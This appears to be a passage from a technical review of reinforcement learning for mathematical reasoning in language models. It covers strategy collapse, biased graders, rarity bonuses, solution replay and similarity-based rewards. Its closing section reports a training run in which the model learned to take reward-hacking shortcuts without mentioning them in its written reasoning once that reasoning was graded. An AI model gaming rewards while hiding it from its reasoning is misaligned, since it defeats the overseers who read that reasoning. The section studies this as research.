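According to the theorem, training with a penalty should preserve the 70–30 split if it reaches the optimum. Without the penalty, any mixture of valid routes earns the same average reward, so the objective does not restore a route that has become less common.

d'Aliberti and colleagues describe a feedback loop that makes such losses grow. A route with a small early lead appears in more of the samples, gets more reinforcement and becomes more common still. If a model writes 16 solutions per problem, a route with a 30% share appears at least once in 99.7% of batches. At a 2% share it appears in only 28% of them, and training rarely has an example to reinforce. Keeping several branches during a search can protect a route that the model still writes, but it can't recover one that the model has stopped writing.

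Other work supports this account. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse among equally rewarded outcomes to the usual goal of maximizing average reward. Huang and colleagues measured how much an update that makes one solution more likely also changes the probability of another. When a language model classified two solutions as using the same method, making one more likely usually made the other more likely too. The effect was weak or negative when the methods differed.

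A KL penalty should counteract the loop, but a weak one may fail. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a model may be unable to represent the ideal distribution, which contains only valid solutions in their original proportions, but may still be able to write one valid solution almost every time. If the penalty is weak, training favors a model that does this, because its answers are nearly always valid. The paper presents this as a qualitative prediction.

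Narrowing may eventually lower accuracy too. Huang and colleagues trained models from two families with five common methods, and accuracy often improved for a while and then fell abruptly. They used their theory to derive a signal that rises as solutions become more alike, and this signal crossed its warning level before accuracy fell. This fits their claim that the loss of strategies causes the collapse, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. They note that on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, a model can concentrate on one strategy without a collapse in accuracy.

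### Telling the two causes apart

If a trained model writes almost nothing but Route A, the final shares don't reveal whether the grader or the feedback loop was responsible. An experiment could separate them by training copies of one model on the same problems with different checks:

| Check used in training | Route A accepted | Route B accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 100% | 100% |
| Equally unreliable for both routes | 84.5% | 84.5% |
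| Biased against Route B | 95% | 60% |
| Biased against Route A | 60% | 95% |

Any loss of variety under the exact check comes from training itself. The second and third checks both reject 15.5% of solutions at the start, so any extra loss of Route B under the third comes from the bias, not from a noisier reward. The fourth check tests whether a biased grader can make the less common route dominate, instead of the more common one as usual. Each version would need several runs, because chance affects which route becomes more common early in training.

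ModeBench would suit this experiment because its program already identifies each solution, and researchers could add the rejections deliberately. The ModeBench study used only the exact check, so it isolates the effect of training but doesn't measure the effect of a biased grader. Studies that train with a step scorer or a marking scheme and then count strategies may combine both effects, so they need a comparison run with a final-answer check to separate them.

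### Correct answers in the wrong form

Even a final-answer check can reject valid solutions if it doesn't recognise how an answer is written. *TinyV* (2025) says such errors are pervasive in reinforcement learning and severely reduce its efficiency. A rejected correct solution counts as a failure, so training makes the model less likely to produce it.

The proposed correction is a small language model trained on real and artificial examples of wrongly and rightly rejected answers. A rule-based check runs first, and the small model rechecks only the answers that the rules rejected. This takes much less compute than having a large model check everything. The small model can't add false rejections, because it is only given answers that were already rejected, but it can add false acceptances, and reinforcement learning would then reward those wrong answers.

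A model can keep its route to a solution if the grader rejects only the form of the answer. In the tower problem, a model that rearranges nine cubes can learn to write 1,260 instead of 9!/(2!3!4!). This corresponds to the milder version of the share calculation, in which the model can move to a version of its route that the grader accepts. If a step scorer marks down the rearrangement itself, the model has no accepted version to move to. Early in training, though, rejecting the form may also make a route less common if the route usually ends in an unrecognised form and the model has not yet learned to rewrite its answers.

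### Rewarding rare strategies

An ordinary check gives the thousandth copy of a solution the same reward as the first, so researchers have tried to reward rare solutions more. In *Rewarding the Rare* (2026), a model writes several solutions to a problem, and a language-model judge reads them together and groups those with the same main idea. Correct solutions in small groups then influence the training update more than those in large groups.

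A simple version of this idea would divide each correct solution's reward by the size of its group:

adjusted reward = reward / number of solutions in the group

If six correct solutions use Route A and two use Route B, each Route A solution gets 1/6 and each Route B solution gets 1/2. Each route then receives 1 in total, so Route A no longer gains from being common. This method requires an extra judging step for every batch, with a prompt that contains all the written reasoning.

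The bonus depends on the correctness check, so if the check rejects Route B, there is no reward to increase. A wrong solution that passes may get an especially large bonus, because an unusual mistake will often form its own group. If the check covers only the final answer, the bonus would treat the miscount in the counting problem as a rare strategy.

How the judge distinguishes strategies also matters. If it puts Routes A and B in one group, the less common route gets no advantage. If it separates solutions by wording, the model can get the bonus by rephrasing. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) tries to prevent this when comparing training methods. A judge first summarises each solution's strategy without being told which method produced the solution or whether it is correct. It then groups the shuffled summaries, with instructions to ignore differences in notation, order of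 computation, checking and level of detail.

An earlier project, CreativeMath, used broader criteria. Ye, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Creativity of LLMs in Proposing Novel Solutions to Mathematical Problems*, collected 6,469 competition problems with 14,223 human solutions. They showed models one or more known solutions to a problem and asked for a new one. After consulting several mathematicians, they treated two solutions as different if they met any of these conditions:

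- They use fundamentally different methods, such as algebra and geometry.
- Their intermediate steps differ significantly.
- They rely on different assumptions or conditions.
- One applies to a broader class of problems.
- One is much simpler or more complex.

Three language models judged the results. A solution counted as correct only if all three agreed, and as new if at least two did. The judges then compared each new solution with the remaining human solutions to see whether its method was missing only from the model's prompt or from the whole collection.

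Requiring all three judges to agree reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. If each judge independently rejected 5% of correct solutions, the three together would reject about 14%. The judges were told to check only whether the new solution reached the same result as the known ones, so the correctness stage was closer to checking the final answer than to checking the reasoning.

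The last criterion can also count a longer write-up as a new strategy, while the instructions in *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* would treat it as the same one, so strategy counts from the two projects are not comparable. Ye and colleagues found that extra known solutions generally made models more accurate but also made it harder for them to find a new one. The models they tested are more than two years old, so their method is now more useful than their ranking of the models.

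### Practising every solution that worked

d'Aliberti and colleagues leave the reward unchanged and have the model practise its earlier successes. The first time it solves a training problem in a particular way, the program stores that solution. Later updates make all the stored solutions to the problem more likely, with equal weight:

replay loss = average over stored solutions of (−log probability of the solution / its length)

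If the model has produced Route A 900 times and Route B once, it trains on one example of each. The method needs no additional sampling, but each time training returns to a problem, it adds an update on up to 16 stored solutions.

The Re:Max version combines replay with MaxRL, a reinforcement learning method. On the easiest level of ModeBench, a model with half a billion parameters trained this way had a pass@8 90% higher than with Dr.GRPO. It also had 1.9 times as many effective solutions, a count that gives less weight to rare ones. MaxRL may account for part of these gains, but replay also improved both accuracy and variety when the researchers added it to Dr.GRPO.

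They also tested whether weighting solutions equally matters. When the model practised solutions in proportion to how often it had found them, variety was lower, most clearly in three of the five kinds of task, and accuracy was about the same overall. Strengthening the KL penalty also preserved variety, but at the same level of variety, the model solved fewer problems on average than with replay. The penalty did better in the Python and ingredient tasks, where the starting model's solutions were already varied.

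Replay could partly protect a route from a biased grader. If the grader accepts Route B 60% of the time, the program stores it after one success, although the ordinary reward still favors Route A. If the grader always rejects Route B, the program never stores it. If the grader accepts a wrong solution, replay keeps the model practising it. Outside specially built tasks, a program usually can't tell which route a solution takes, so a judge would have to decide what to store.

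Mesh Learning, the method that Huang and colleagues propose, asks for different strategies from the start. Before training, a language model suggests four ways to approach each problem, and the model in training then writes solutions under each suggestion. For each strategy, the program measures how much its correct solutions have gained in probability:

growth = average log probability now − average log probability under the starting model

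Training adds a penalty when some strategies grow faster than others. If all four strategies grow equally, there is no penalty, so the model can still improve. The suggestions only have to be produced once, and the trained model doesn't need them.

Qwen3-4B solved 56.7% of the 2026 AIME problems after Mesh Learning, compared with 43.3% for the best of the ordinary methods. With 128 attempts per problem, it led by 32.6 points. Adding only the suggestions to GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, left its score at 43.3%, so the balancing seems important. However, these results measure correct answers rather than variety. The method also doesn't protect strategies that the suggesting model leaves out.

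### Rewards for resembling an expert

Training that rewards resemblance to one expert solution probably narrows the range of derivations a model produces, but it can raise accuracy. The benefit is clearest on problems the model almost never solves. If every attempt fails, a final-answer check gives them all the same reward and the model learns nothing, whereas a similarity score can still reward better steps more than worse ones.

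Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with 1,000 difficult problems and solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the problem and the expert's first few steps, and asked it for the next one. The reward was the similarity between the two texts:

reward = 2M / T

M is the number of matching elements, which a program finds by looking for the longest identical passage and then searching on either side of it. T is the combined length of the two steps. The reward does not depend on any private thinking the model does before it writes the step.

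Text similarity can score an invalid step above a valid one. Suppose the expert's step is "50+20-10=60" and the score is twice the number of matching characters divided by the combined length of the two steps. The valid Route B step "100-40=60" has 7 matching characters out of a combined 20, so it scores 14/20 = 0.70. The miscount "50+10=60" has 8 matching characters out of a combined 19, so it scores 16/19 = 0.84.

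Even so, the trained model did substantially better on competition mathematics than models trained by imitating the full solutions or by final-answer rewards. Imitation made the model worse than before training. Training on similarity first and then on final answers gave the best results. The method also helped with software tasks. These results support using expert steps to get a model started on problems it can't yet solve. Deng and colleagues measured accuracy but not variety. Later training with a final-answer reward can restore other derivations only if the model still sometimes writes them.

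Comparing the kinds of activity in a solution, instead of its text, leaves more room for other routes. *Rewarding Structural Conformance of Reasoning using Process Mining* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) does this with process mining, a set of techniques for analysing records of how people or machines carry out a procedure. A language model labels each step with one of 20 activities, such as formulating a strategy, applying a formula or checking validity, and a program compares the resulting sequence with that of a teacher model.

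The comparison has two parts. Fitness falls when the solution's sequence departs from the teacher's, and precision falls when it allows activities that the teacher's sequence doesn't contain. If each sequence has five activities and the best alignment leaves one unmatched on each side, fitness is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. The reward, called TACReward, is the harmonic mean of the two:

TACReward = 2 × fitness × precision / (fitness + precision)

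Training adds this to the usual reward for a correct answer. Routes A and B could both consist of choosing a strategy, applying a formula, simplifying and concluding, so both could match the same teacher. The miscount could match it too. Route C would probably look different because it repeats one check many times.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for 240 steps using four reinforcement learning methods, with and without TACReward. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

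| Method | Without TACReward | With TACReward |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 22.3% | 20.8% |
| RLOO | 20.4% | 21.6% |
| GRPO | 19.9% | 22.5% |
| GSPO | 17.2% | 30.7% |

The paper gives 32.5% for the last figure, but that is the average over seven tests. The average over the same five tests is 30.7%. More than half of the GSPO gain comes from one test, a Korean college entrance exam on which the score rose from 16.7% to 53.3%, so the evidence for a benefit is positive but uneven.

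Removing either part of the reward lowered accuracy. The model wrote longer solutions with fitness alone, presumably to avoid leaving out any of the teacher's steps, and shorter ones with precision alone. Using both also gave the lowest entropy, meaning the model's next-word predictions were the most certain. Lower entropy could accompany a loss of variety, but it doesn't show whether the derivations vary less or only their wording does.

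In another test on a smaller model, the researchers replaced a teacher that answered 94.2% of the training problems correctly with one that answered 67.8% correctly. The trained model's score on MATH problems fell from 49.8% to 44.2%. They conclude that the pattern of activities is still useful even when the teacher's answer is wrong. If so, the reward trains the model to organise its work in a certain way more than to follow a particular derivation, and would restrict its solutions less than text similarity would. Counting the strategies the model uses before and after training would test this.

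### When the reward reaches the written reasoning

Rewarding written steps relies on the assumption that changing the text also changes how the model solves problems. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives a reason for caution about this assumption. Google analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, in which the reward could depend on the model's written reasoning, and looked for reward hacks (shortcuts that get a high score without properly doing the task).

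*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from the report in which terms related to such hacking became 61% less frequent during training, but solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the reward could no longer depend on the written reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that direct pressure on that reasoning caused the decline.

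The result shows that grading written reasoning can change what a model writes more than what it does. It doesn't show that models hide sound but unusual methods, because shortcuts of this kind aren't valid alternatives.
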